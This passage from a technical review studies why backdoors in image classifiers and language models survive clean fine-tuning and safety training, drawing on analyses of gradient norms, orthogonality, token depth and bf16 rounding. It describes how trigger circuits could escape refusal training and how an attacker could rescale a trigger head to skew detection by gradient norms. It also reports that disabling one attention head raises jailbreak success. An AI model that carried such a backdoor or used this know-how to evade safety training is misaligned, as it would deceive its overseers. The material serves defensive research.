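Zhu and colleagues proposed a remedy, FT-SAM, that makes the model temporarily worse at clean images. At each step, the training program moves the weights a short distance in a direction that raises the clean loss. It computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights:

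$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \nabla L(w_t + \epsilon_t), \qquad \epsilon_t = \rho\, \frac{T^2 \nabla L(w_t)}{\|T \nabla L(w_t)\|}.$$

$T$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so larger weights move further, and $\rho$ sets the overall distance. The data are still only clean images.

With FT-SAM, neurons that responded more strongly to the trigger had larger gradient norms. The average success rate across ten attacks fell to 2.47 percent, compared with 38.81 percent after plain fine-tuning. The Blended attack's success rate fell to 4.91 percent. Neither kind of training included the trigger, so its absence cannot explain why the backdoor survived plain fine-tuning.

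The rising gradient norms are harder to interpret. FT-SAM computes its gradient at the shifted weights, so its norms are not measured at the same point as those from plain fine-tuning. The shift is also larger for large weights, which in these models tend to belong to the neurons that respond most to the trigger, so the method may produce part of the correlation. The link between large weights and backdoors does not hold for every attack, since Li and colleagues found that two others, DFST and LIRA, may give backdoor filters smaller weights.

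Targeting large weights does not matter much. When Zhu and colleagues removed the scaling by weight size, average attack success was still only 4.19 percent. Most of the benefit seems to come from moving the model away from a point where clean images produce no useful gradient. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also starts from the shape of the loss, arguing that the loss is less smooth in a backdoored model.

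A simple penalty on large weights can also remove a backdoor. At the usual settings in these experiments, weight decay would shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only about 1 percent over 1,000 steps. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty about a hundred times as strong, enough to shrink such a weight by more than 60 percent. The Blended attack's success rate fell to 7.73 percent, and clean accuracy dropped by less than two points, but the LF attack, which uses a low-frequency pattern, still worked on 33.13 percent of triggered images. The penalty probably speeds up the forgetting that *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* describes. It shrinks every weight, and training on clean images rebuilds only the weights that clean classification needs.

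### The same training, very different outcomes

Plain fine-tuning almost eliminated some backdoors but barely affected others. Attack success fell from 98.90 to 1.26 percent for WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the image as its trigger, but only from 99.06 to 93.89 percent for LF. The fine-tuning data contained neither trigger, and both models started with a clean accuracy of about 93 percent, so these factors don't explain the difference.

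The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the network. Zhu and colleagues tested BadNets, which uses a small white square as its trigger, on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes. Fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 0.44 percent in PreAct-ResNet18 but left it at 99.45 percent in VGG19-BN. VGG19-BN's clean accuracy rose from 43.56 to 49.84 percent during the same fine-tuning. Saturation is therefore a poor explanation for that case, because the model was still learning from clean images while it kept the backdoor.

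Individual figures may also be unstable. For the Trojan attack on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate after fine-tuning was 99.70 percent with 1 percent of the clean data, 35.50 percent with 5 percent, and 99.61 percent with 10 percent. There is no obvious reason why doubling the clean data would help a backdoor survive, so some of this difference is probably variation between runs.

### When the gradients are perpendicular

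A backdoor can also survive large updates if they point in directions that do not affect it. In *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (2024), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with BadNets, reaching 73 percent clean accuracy and 100 percent attack success. They then trained it for another 100 epochs on clean images alone. Clean accuracy rose to 91 percent, which requires substantial gradients, but attack success stayed at 100 percent.

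Zhu and colleagues cut the same attack's success rate to 1.70 percent by fine-tuning a fully trained CIFAR-10 model. The two studies differ in network and training procedure, so the comparison is loose. Still, the backdoor survived in the model that had more left to learn from the clean images, which is the opposite of what happened with CLA and SIG.

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer is orthogonality: the gradients on clean and triggered images are nearly perpendicular, which makes $\mathcal{K}$ small. For squared error and a network that behaves almost linearly around its current weights, their result has the form

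$$\tilde r_b \le 2 r_b + M\, \|\tilde Y_c\|^2\, \|\Phi_c^\top \Phi_b\|_F^2.$$

Here $r_b$ and $\tilde r_b$ are the model's errors on the backdoor task before and after clean training. $\tilde Y_c$ is the initial gap between the model's predictions on clean images and their labels, and $\Phi_c$ and $\Phi_b$ contain the output gradients on clean and triggered images. $M$ contains the remaining terms, which depend on the clean data. $\tilde Y_c$ is small when the model fits the clean data well, and $\Phi_c^\top \Phi_b$ is small when the clean and triggered gradients are perpendicular. Either condition can guarantee that the backdoor survives. Zhang and colleagues also infer that a large overlap between the gradients removes the backdoor, but this does not follow from an upper bound.

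In a linear model, the separation can be exact. The clean part of the hinge-loss gradient above is a weighted sum of clean inputs, so it is zero in any direction where every clean input is zero. Peinemann and colleagues prove that a poison sample in such a direction leaves the model's predictions on clean data unchanged. Theoretical work still commonly assumes near-orthogonality, and *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) derives some of its results under a condition it calls generic trigger orthogonality.

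In real networks, the separation is only partial. Zhang and colleagues averaged the whole model's loss gradient over 1,024 clean images and over 1,024 triggered ones, then computed the angle between the two averages. At the end of training, the angle ranged from 43 degrees for the Composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary image features, to 79 degrees for BadNets. They treat about 70 degrees as orthogonal, but the cosine of 70 degrees is 0.34, so a small step against the clean gradient still lowers the backdoor loss about a third as much as an equally long step against the triggered gradient. This slightly strengthens the backdoor.

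If the angle determined how well a backdoor survives fine-tuning, backdoors with larger angles should survive better. The table compares the angles that Zhang and colleagues measured with the fine-tuning results of Zhu and colleagues for the seven attacks with measurements in both papers. Input-aware and SSBA generate a different trigger for each image.

| Attack | Angle between gradients | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
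|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 93.79% | 1.70% |
| Trojan | 75.2° | 99.99% | 35.50% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 97.71% | 82.22% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 97.87% | 5.74% |
| Input-aware | 70.7° | 98.35% | 65.85% |
| SSBA | 70.0° | 97.07% | 90.04% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 98.90% | 1.26% |

There is no clear relationship between the angle and whether fine-tuning removed the backdoor. Blended and SIG have almost the same angle but opposite outcomes, and fine-tuning removed the backdoors with the smallest and largest angles. The models came from separate training runs, which adds noise, and one angle for a whole network can't show whether the trigger circuit receives any gradient.

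Zhang and colleagues found that a large angle tends to make a backdoor *easier* to remove with defenses that prune neurons or make the model unlearn it. BadNets' success rate fell below 4 percent under each of three such defenses, while Composite's stayed above 90 percent. The researchers' explanation is that a defender can more easily isolate a backdoor that is separate from clean processing. SIG was an exception, with an angle of 72 degrees but a 79 percent success rate after Liu and colleagues' fine-pruning.

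## Gradient norms of attention heads during reinforcement learning

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gradient on every attention head in language models. The models had no planted backdoor and were trained on mathematics, coding and instruction-following rather than safety. The researchers also tried training only the heads with the smallest gradients, which gives some idea of what a low gradient norm implies.

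### What a head's norm measures

Each attention head $h$ is one component here, with weights $\theta_h$. For a set of heads $S$, the squared gradient norms add:

$$\mathcal{G}(S) = \|\nabla_{\theta_S} L\| = \sqrt{\sum_{h \in S} \|\nabla_{\theta_h} L\|^2}.$$

Shi and colleagues interpret this quantity through gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If only the heads in $S$ train, their weights move at the rate $d\theta_S/dt = -\nabla_{\theta_S} L$. By the chain rule, the loss then changes at the rate

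$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \nabla_{\theta_S} L \cdot \frac{d\theta_S}{dt} = -\mathcal{G}(S)^2.$$

Under gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, a head's squared gradient norm is the rate at which training that head lowers the loss. A head with a tenth of another head's norm therefore lowers the loss a hundredth as fast. This ratio would not carry over to real runs, because they take finite steps and usually use Adam, which largely equalizes step sizes.

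### Training the heads with the smallest gradients

Shi and colleagues ranked the attention heads of Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 by gradient norm before training. They then trained either the top half or the bottom half with reinforcement learning for 400 to 600 steps, keeping the rest of the model frozen. For comparison, they also trained a random half and all the heads. The table gives the Qwen3 models' accuracy in percent on test sets similar to the training data.

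| Model and task | Untrained | Bottom half | Random half | Top half | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, math | 26.6 | 30.9 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, instructions | 41.7 | 47.0 | 51.6 | 57.3 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, coding | 53.7 | 57.8 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, math | 42.4 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 56.9 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, instructions | 50.5 | 52.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 56.2 |
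| Qwen3-4B, coding | 64.6 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 69.8 | 65.1 |

The top half gained more than the bottom half in every case, but the bottom half also improved. On math with Qwen3-4B, the bottom half gained 8.4 points, compared with 14.5 for the top half. Across the six cases, its gain was between 20 and 71 percent of the top half's. In Mistral, where the researchers tested only instruction-following, the bottom half reached 53.5 percent, 16.4 points below the top half.

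Raising the learning rate for the lower-ranked half of the attention heads helped in some cases but usually did not close the gap with the top half. Shi and colleagues trained the lower half in the Qwen3 models on math and instruction-following at learning rates of 3×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁶ and 7×10⁻⁶, while keeping the top half at 3×10⁻⁶. Step size therefore probably does not fully explain the gap, and the low-ranked heads seem to have less to contribute to these tasks.

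This result bears on the low-gradient claim because it shows that training can change a low-ranked head. However, the experiment makes this easier for the bottom half of the heads by freezing the top half. When all heads train together, the top-ranked heads may fit the data first, which would shrink the gradient for every head, as in the saturated image classifiers.

Averaging over half of a model's heads is also a very coarse way to study a trigger. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled one head in Llama-2-7B-Chat for each harmful request, choosing the head that most affected the model's refusal. This removed about 0.006 percent of the parameters and raised the average attack success rate from 4 to 64 percent. If a trigger circuit is equally small, we could learn almost nothing about it from an average over half of the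 heads.

### Heads that rank low on every task

The rankings hardly depended on the task. Shi and colleagues compared them by Spearman distance, which is 0 for identical rankings and averages 1 for unrelated ones. The distance was 0.044 to 0.121 between different tasks and 0.025 to 0.067 between separate samples of the same task. In Qwen3-1.7B, the math and instruction-following rankings were slightly closer to each other than two rankings from separate coding samples.

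A low gradient norm during safety training may not be due to the trigger's absence. If a backdoored model's trigger head ranks in the bottom tenth of heads by gradient norm during safety training, and also during training on math, coding and instruction-following, its low rank probably has little to do with the trigger. A more informative test would be to compute the head's norm on matched prompts with and without the trigger, and compare the change with the change in other heads.

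A layer's depth is another influence unrelated to triggers. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) compared models' activations before and after fine-tuning and found that the change grew towards the output in 189 of 190 ordinary runs. To test whether larger updates in the later layers explained this, Billa rescaled each layer's update to a thousandth of the size of that layer's weights. With ordinary next-token training, the increase towards the output disappeared in Pythia-160m but became steeper in GPT-2.

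Changes in earlier layers also alter the activations in later ones, so Billa's measurements don't directly show how much gradient each layer receives. They still suggest comparing a trigger head with other heads in its own layer, especially if it is an early head that detects a word. The right comparison may also depend on the data. *Layer-wise Gradient Disentanglement* (2026) reports that in DPO, the semantic complexity of the examples mainly drives updates to the lower layers, while uncertainty about which response is better affects the upper layers.

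### How one safety step changes the triggered loss

Even a perfectly measured norm leaves out the direction of the gradient. Let $L_s$ be the loss on the safety data and $L_t$ the loss on triggered prompts with safe responses as the targets, so that a lower $L_t$ means a weaker backdoor. To first order, one step of plain gradient descent on the safety data changes $L_t$ by the inner product of its gradient with the step:

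$$\Delta L_t \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_t \cdot \nabla L_s = -\eta \sum_c \langle \nabla_{\theta_c} L_t,\ \nabla_{\theta_c} L_s \rangle.$$

The sum runs over all components $c$ of the model, which must not overlap. This interference formula for losses is the counterpart of Ren's formula for log-probabilities. With Adam, the component's actual update replaces $-\eta \nabla_{\theta_c} L_s$.

Each inner product equals the two norms multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Shi and colleagues drop the cosine to get a bound in their Proposition 7. They consider a model that has learned task $A$ and now learns task $B$ by gradient flow, using only the heads in $S_B$. The loss on task $A$ then changes at the rate $-\langle \nabla_{\theta_{S_B}} L_A, \nabla_{\theta_{S_B}} L_B \rangle$. Since a cosine is never larger than 1 in size,

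$$\left|\frac{dL_A}{dt}\right| \le \mathcal{G}_A(S_B)\, \mathcal{G}_B(S_B).$$

With triggered prompts as task $A$ and safety training as task $B$, a small product of gradient norms guarantees that the triggered loss changes slowly. When the product is large, the loss may still change slowly, because the cosine between the gradients can be anywhere between −1 and 1. A bound on the total change also has to include every component that trains. If the trigger circuit's safety gradient is zero, its own term is zero, but updates to shared layers can still remove the behavior, as the shared gain did in the small network.

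The GELU version of that network shows how misleading the norms can be. The table gives each parameter's gradient on the untriggered and triggered prompts, with loss $z^2/2$ for both.

| Parameter | Safety gradient | Triggered gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.524 | 3.524 | 1.847 |
| $u_2$ | −0.083 | 2.965 | −0.247 |
| $w$ | 0 | 11.453 | 0 |
| $\beta$ | 0.131 | −11.453 | −1.500 |
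| Sum | | | 0.100 |

The change in $u_1$ lowers the triggered loss by $1.847\eta$, but the changes in the trigger circuit raise it by $1.747\eta$, so it falls by only $0.100\eta$. If the trainer froze the trigger circuit, the triggered loss would initially fall about 18 times as fast.

Multiplying the norms of the two full gradients gives a bound of 9.2 on the sum, about 90 times its true value of 0.100. Reversing the signs of the trigger circuit's safety gradients would raise the sum to 3.593 without changing any norm, so a researcher with only the norms could not distinguish a safety step that barely affects the backdoor from one that weakens it 36 times as fast.

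The same effect occurs within ordinary preference training. Writing $g^+$ and $g^-$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and dispreferred responses, one DPO step changes the preferred response's log-probability by approximately

$$\eta \beta w \left(\|g^+\|^2 - \langle g^+, g^- \rangle\right),$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's constant and not the small network's threshold. If the inner product exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$, the preferred response becomes *less* likely, although the loss was meant to favor it. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call this coupling gradient entanglement.

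### What survives when training uses other heads

Shi and colleagues also trained models on one task after another, which is close to a direct test of the locality argument, but with an ordinary skill instead of a backdoor. In one experiment, they trained only the top half of Qwen3-4B's heads on coding, then only the bottom half on instruction-following. Coding accuracy fell from 69.0 to 68.3 percent during the second stage, compared with a fall from 65.1 to 54.8 percent when they trained all the heads in both stages.

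In a follow-up, the researchers checked where the first skill was stored. After Qwen3-4B had learned math and then instruction-following in separate halves of its attention heads, they reset the math heads to their original weights. Math accuracy fell from 60.0 to 42.6 percent, almost exactly the untrained model's 42.4 percent, while instruction-following rose by 0.8 points. In this case, the math gain depended almost entirely on the heads that the second stage had not changed.

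A behavior can survive later training if its own components are frozen, at least when the other components change modestly. Some skills also survived when their components kept training. When Qwen3-1.7B learned instruction-following and then math with all its heads trainable throughout, its instruction-following accuracy fell by just 0.1 points. Training every parameter of Qwen3-4B on coding and then instruction-following lowered its coding accuracy by only 0.5 points, though that run used a smaller learning rate. These are mostly single runs, and the scores vary by a few points between seeds. Still, training two skills on the same heads led to substantial forgetting in one case and almost none in another.

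### The same head with a different norm

A head's norm also depends on how the model divides a computation between two weight matrices. Zhou and colleagues write attention with separate value and output matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts information from the text, and the head's part of the output matrix, $W_O$, writes it back into the model's running state. Only their product affects what the model computes:

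$$(aW_V)\left(\tfrac{1}{a}W_O\right) = W_V W_O.$$

Multiplying the value matrix $W_V$ by $a$ and dividing the output matrix $W_O$ by $a$ therefore leaves every output unchanged but changes the gradients. If $G$ is the gradient with respect to the product $W_V W_O$, the chain rule gives $G W_O^\top$ for the value matrix and $W_V^\top G$ for the output matrix. The rescaling makes the first $a$ times smaller and the second $a$ times larger.

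Suppose both gradients initially have a norm of 1, so their combined norm is about 1.41. With $a = 10$, the norms become 0.1 and 10, and the combined norm is about 10. The head's measured gradient has grown sevenfold although the model behaves identically on every prompt. For this pair of matrices, rescaling can raise the combined norm without limit, but it can't lower it below

$$\sqrt{2\,\|\nabla_{W_V} L\|\,\|\nabla_{W_O} L\|}.$$

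A researcher could report this minimum instead, since it is the same for every $a$. This solution is incomplete because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between $W_V$ and $W_O$ also preserves the function. In models where several heads share a value matrix, including Qwen3 and Mistral, the rescaling must apply to the whole group.

Under plain gradient descent, the rescaled head would train faster at first, so its larger norm is not a measurement error. But the norm depends on an arbitrary choice of scale as well as on the head's function. Weight decay tends to balance the two matrices, so extreme ratios are unlikely in ordinary training. However, an attacker could rescale a trigger head after planting a backdoor without visibly changing the model's behavior.

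Shi and colleagues treat the value and output matrices as one in their theory, so the theory doesn't show how to compare heads in models that store them separately.

### Which tokens supply the gradient

A few tokens can supply most of a language model's gradient. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, the reverse of safety training, and found much larger gradient norms for the first few response tokens than for later ones. After six optimizer steps, the share of harmful responses had risen from 1.5 to 87.9 percent.

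Qi and colleagues then repeated the attack with a loss that kept the model's predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's and constrained later tokens only weakly. The model responded harmfully 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 88.9 percent after standard fine-tuning. The same constraint made it harder to plant a backdoor. Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 90.9 percent of harmful requests containing the trigger after standard training and 10.9 percent after training with the constraint.

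Later work has tried to explain the pattern. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) attributes it partly to early tokens influencing all later predictions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Once a response has started with a refusal, even the base model can predict much of the rest, so the model has little to learn from those tokens.

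They prove that if the base model gives the next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$, the gradient of its predicted probabilities is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how sensitive the raw scores are to the parameters. But in their measurements, the probability of later tokens levelled off at around 0.5. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound is $C$, which is no restriction. The theorem therefore describes an ideal case, and the real decline in gradient should be more gradual.

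For reinforcement learning, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives an exact zero. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the full response, given its tokens up to position $t$. The gradient of expected harm is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

If the first few tokens determine whether the response is harmful, later token choices don't affect $h_t$, and their covariance terms are zero. An attention head can still receive a large gradient from the first tokens, because it uses the same weights at every position. Later positions contribute zero gradient only on average, so a small batch will usually give some gradient there by chance.

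A token's position may affect its gradient less than the model's uncertainty does. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that a token's gradient norm in GRPO is roughly proportional to 1 minus its probability. A token with a probability of 10 percent would therefore contribute a gradient about nine times as large as one with a probability of 90 percent, wherever it appears. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) finds that likely tokens can dominate the gradient instead when the trainer takes many optimizer steps on the same batch of responses. This happens because GRPO ignores some updates that would move a token's probability too far from its value when the model wrote the response, and unlikely tokens hit that limit more often.

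The position of the safety decision can also move. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a request before committing to an answer. The difference between the trained and untrained models' predictions then spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision, instead of concentrating on the first tokens. This compares outputs rather than gradients, but it fits the idea that training acts mainly where the response is still undecided.

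A backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests acts at the first few tokens, where ordinary refusal training also produces most of its gradient. A backdoor that inserts a flaw halfway through a program acts much later. Its circuit could have a low gradient norm in refusal training only because the early tokens dominate the sum, even if some of the same heads would receive substantial gradient from training on code.

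## Weights that reinforcement learning seemed not to touch

Developers seldom publish the gradients from their training runs, but they do publish checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Outside researchers therefore often study training by comparing the checkpoints from before and after it. The difference between them is the parameter displacement, which was a poor guide to the gradient in the small network. A recent dispute about reinforcement learning shows that the same can be true in full-sized language models.

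### Most weights looked unchanged

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints of ten models from before and after reinforcement learning, a term they also use for DPO and similar preference methods. They counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this test, 68.5 to 96.0 percent of each model's weights were unchanged, including 86.0 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which trained for more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 percent of weights unchanged.

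The researchers had 21 checkpoints from one training run, which used PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate reasoning steps. They classed 72 percent of the weights as never updated, 8 percent as having updates that cancelled out, and 20 percent as consistently updated. About 7 percent of weights changed between one checkpoint and the next, and the researchers describe these as the weights that "receive a non-zero gradient update". They thus treat an unchanged value as a sign that there was no gradient.

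If that were right, it would support the locality argument, since a trigger circuit could easily consist of weights that training never changes. But even on this reading, training left no large component unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly all the matrices in similar proportions, and only the layer normalization weights, which rescale activations between layers, stayed almost entirely the same. An attention head in a model with 7 billion parameters can have about 2 million weights, so even if 80 percent of them are unchanged, training has altered 400,000.

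Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a DPO run and a PRIME run, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The resulting models performed at least as well as the originals on every test. With PRIME, for example, accuracy on a set of 500 math problems was 72.2 percent, compared with 69.8 percent after ordinary training. More than 90 percent of the weights ended at the same value as in the original run. The frozen weights therefore seem to have contributed little, as one would expect if they had received no gradient, but rounding could also explain this.

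### How rounding hides an update

Most current language models store their weights in bfloat16 (bf16), a 16-bit number format that keeps about three significant decimal digits. It has 128 evenly spaced values between each power of two and the next, so the gaps are wider for larger numbers. A change too small to reach the next value disappears when the program rounds the result.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, give a rule of thumb for the smallest change that registers:

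$$|\Delta w| \approx \frac{|w|}{256}.$$

A weight of 0.02 must therefore change by about 0.00008 before its bf16 value changes. With Adam, a typical step is about as large as the learning rate, which was 0.000003 in these researchers' main experiments, so the weight would need about 26 steps in the same direction. (The exact gap between neighboring bf16 values near 0.02 is 0.00012. A weight that starts exactly on one of these values needs to move half that far, which takes about 20 steps.) Mukherjee and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0000005 in their own DPO and PRIME runs, for which the rule of thumb gives about 160 steps.

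The small steps can still add up, because the training program usually keeps a 32-bit master copy of every weight, which is precise enough to record them. Before each forward pass, the program rounds the master copy to bf16 and uses the rounded copy to compute the model's outputs. The master weight can change over many steps before the bf16 copy does. If a program keeps only bf16 weights, any step too small to change the rounded value is lost.

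Miahi and Belilovsky measured both gradients and stored values while training models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on math problems with GRPO. At each step, about 99 percent of parameters had a nonzero gradient, yet about 99 percent of the bf16 values did not change. In a run with 32-bit master weights, the unchanged share stayed above 99.4 percent. So nearly all the weights that looked untouched at a given step had received some gradient.

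This is strong evidence against assuming that an unchanged weight received no gradient. But it doesn't refute the zero-gradient claim for any particular trigger circuit, because one percent of a 7-billion-parameter model is 70 million parameters, far more than such a circuit might need. The measurement also counts only whether a gradient is exactly zero, so it doesn't test the low-gradient claim.

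Rounding also explains why freezing the unchanged weights made little difference. The model computes its outputs from the bf16 copy, so freezing a weight whose updates never reach that copy does not affect the outputs. The experiment therefore shows that these updates were unimportant for that run's behavior, but not that the gradients were absent.

The layer normalization weights also fit this explanation. They usually start training at 1, and a weight of 1 must change by about 0.004 for the change to register. At a learning rate of 0.000003, that takes around 1,300 steps in one direction. Rounding would therefore hide a great deal of movement in these weights, the only type of component that appeared to escape training.

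### A brief gradient can leave a larger mark

A weight with no visible change may have received more gradient than one with a visible change. With Adam, a weight whose gradient keeps changing sign may show no change, while a weight that receives a gradient in only one batch may show one.

Miahi and Belilovsky derive a limit on the size of any single Adam step. In a long run without weight decay, it is

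$$|\Delta w| \le \eta \sqrt{\frac{1 - \beta_1}{1 - \beta_2}},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ control how slowly Adam forgets past gradients and past squared gradients. With PyTorch's default values of 0.9 and 0.999, the limit is ten times the learning rate. Steady gradients produce steps of only about one learning rate. To get larger steps, the researchers simulated 100,000 steps with almost no gradient followed by a run of large gradients, and the step size peaked at 6.57 times the learning rate. Adam's average of squared gradients was still very low after the long quiet period, so the optimizer divided the new gradients by too small a number.

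They regard this sequence as unrealistic for ordinary training, where gradients are rarely absent for long. For a trigger circuit, it is less far-fetched. Suppose that a weight in the circuit gets no gradient for thousands of steps, then gets one from a single batch containing something similar to the trigger, and then none again. The first step is about 3.2 times the learning rate. Adam's momentum keeps moving the weight afterwards, and the total movement is

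$$\eta \sum_{k \ge 0} \frac{0.1 \times 0.9^k}{\sqrt{0.001 \times 0.999^k}} \approx 32\eta,$$

provided that the gradient is well above Adam's tiny constant $\epsilon$. At a learning rate of 0.000003, the weight moves by almost 0.0001, enough to change a stored value of 0.02. A single batch can therefore leave a visible mark on a weight that was otherwise idle.

The result depends heavily on the optimizer's settings. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which many language model developers use, the total movement is only about six times the learning rate, and the same batch would leave the stored value unchanged.

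### How the test for change affects the count

Even for the same pair of checkpoints, the share of weights counted as unchanged depends on the tolerance used. Mukherjee and colleagues report results for several tolerances. The table gives the percentage of unchanged weights in six of their models at their usual tolerance and at one a thousand times smaller.

| Model after training | Method | Tolerance 0.00001 | Tolerance 0.00000001 |
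|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | GRPO | 68.5 | 68.1 |
| Eurus-2 7B | PRIME | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tulu 3 8B | DPO | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Tulu 3 70B | DPO | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Eurus 7B | KTO | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | PPO | 80.8 | 52.5 |

The choice hardly matters for DeepSeek-Math, but it changes the conclusion for the last model from "most weights stayed the same" to "about half stayed the same".

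A fixed tolerance can miss large relative changes in small weights. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one that studied the image classifier) gives the example of a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. The standard tolerance would count it as unchanged, although the two numbers are more than 100 bf16 values apart. For weights above about 0.002, the gap between neighboring bf16 values is wider than the tolerance, so the test catches every stored change. It therefore misses changes only in small weights, which are also the ones that change most easily in bf16.

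Zhu and colleagues instead scale the tolerance to the weight. They count a weight as unchanged if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001 \times \max(|w|, |\hat w|),$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are the values before and after training. Two different bf16 values always differ by more than this, apart from extremely small numbers near zero, so the test is in effect a check that the stored bits are identical.

With this test, they found that reinforcement learning left between 36 and 92 percent of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Most of their models were not in Mukherjee and colleagues' study, so the results of the two studies are not directly comparable. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the old fixed tolerance to some of the same checkpoints, which allows a better comparison. For DeepScaleR, a small model trained on math, they found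 77.4 percent of weights unchanged, while Zhu and colleagues found 53.8 percent. For DeepCoder, the figures were 70.3 and 45.5 percent.

Comparing weights bit by bit removes the error from the tolerance but not the effect of rounding, because the compared values are still in bf16. To test for rounding, Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each step larger and so more likely to change the stored value. They report that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, but give no figures. Miahi and Belilovsky also found that more weights changed as the learning rate rose, although training became unstable above about 0.000005. Both papers cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which most of the sparsity disappeared with 32-bit weights.

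Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates than reinforcement learning, which may also partly explain why it usually changes more weights. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the data. When they fine-tuned a model by supervised learning on selected samples of its own output, about 91 percent of its weights stayed the same. DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7 percent unchanged. The type of training alone is therefore a poor predictor of how many weights change. Wu and colleagues also list one supervised model in which 60 percent of weights were unchanged. But several of these comparisons use public checkpoints whose exact training settings are unknown, so it is hard to separate the effect of the data from that of the learning rate.

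### Why the same weights keep changing

The groups agree that rounding hides many updates, but they disagree about how much of the pattern it explains. Zhu and colleagues argue that precision alone can't account for it, because the training software they used keeps both Adam's running averages and the summed gradients in 32 bits. They propose that the pretrained model biases reinforcement learning towards certain weights, and that rounding then makes the others look untouched.

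Their evidence comes partly from five models that different developers had trained from the same starting model, using different data and methods. They compared the changed weights in one layer for each pair of models. Of the weights that had changed in either model, 55 to 60 percent had changed in both, compared with 37 to 47 percent expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along whole rows or columns of the matrices. Mukherjee and colleagues had found a similar overlap between two runs that differed only in their random seed. Each run shared about 60 percent of its changed weights with the other, compared with 37 percent expected by chance.

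Zhu and colleagues' theory starts from the observation that each step of reinforcement learning changes the model's behavior only slightly. Let $K$ be the largest change in the output distribution that a step may cause, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. If the Fisher information is at least $\mu$ in every direction that the step can take, the length of a small step is at most about

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}.$$

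When an update can change the model's behavior only slightly, the weights can move further in directions that affect the outputs less. Zhu and colleagues argue that training favors these directions and avoids the ones that matter most to the pretrained model. But the limit on behavior change only restricts how far a step can go, and a gradient could still point in a sensitive direction.

To test whether the pretrained weights determine which weights training changes, the researchers altered two layers of a model without changing its outputs. In both layers, they rotated the value and output matrices so that the effects cancelled. In one of the two, they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. After training, the overlap between the weights that changed in this model and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance level in the altered layers and stayed high elsewhere.

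This shows that the locations depend on how the pretrained model's weights are arranged, but it doesn't rule out rounding as the reason. Rotating a matrix changes which entries are large, and so which updates survive rounding. Shuffling the heads moves their weights to new positions, which would lower a position-by-position overlap whether or not rounding is the reason.

Miahi and Belilovsky's results suggest that weight size explains some of the repetition. If a random 1 percent of weights changed at every step, only about 72 percent would be untouched after 32 steps. They found that more than 97 percent of values were the same after 32 steps, so the changes must either fall largely on the same weights or reverse. Rounding would cause both. Very small weights can change at almost every step, and a master weight near the boundary between two bf16 values can make the stored value flip back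 and forth.

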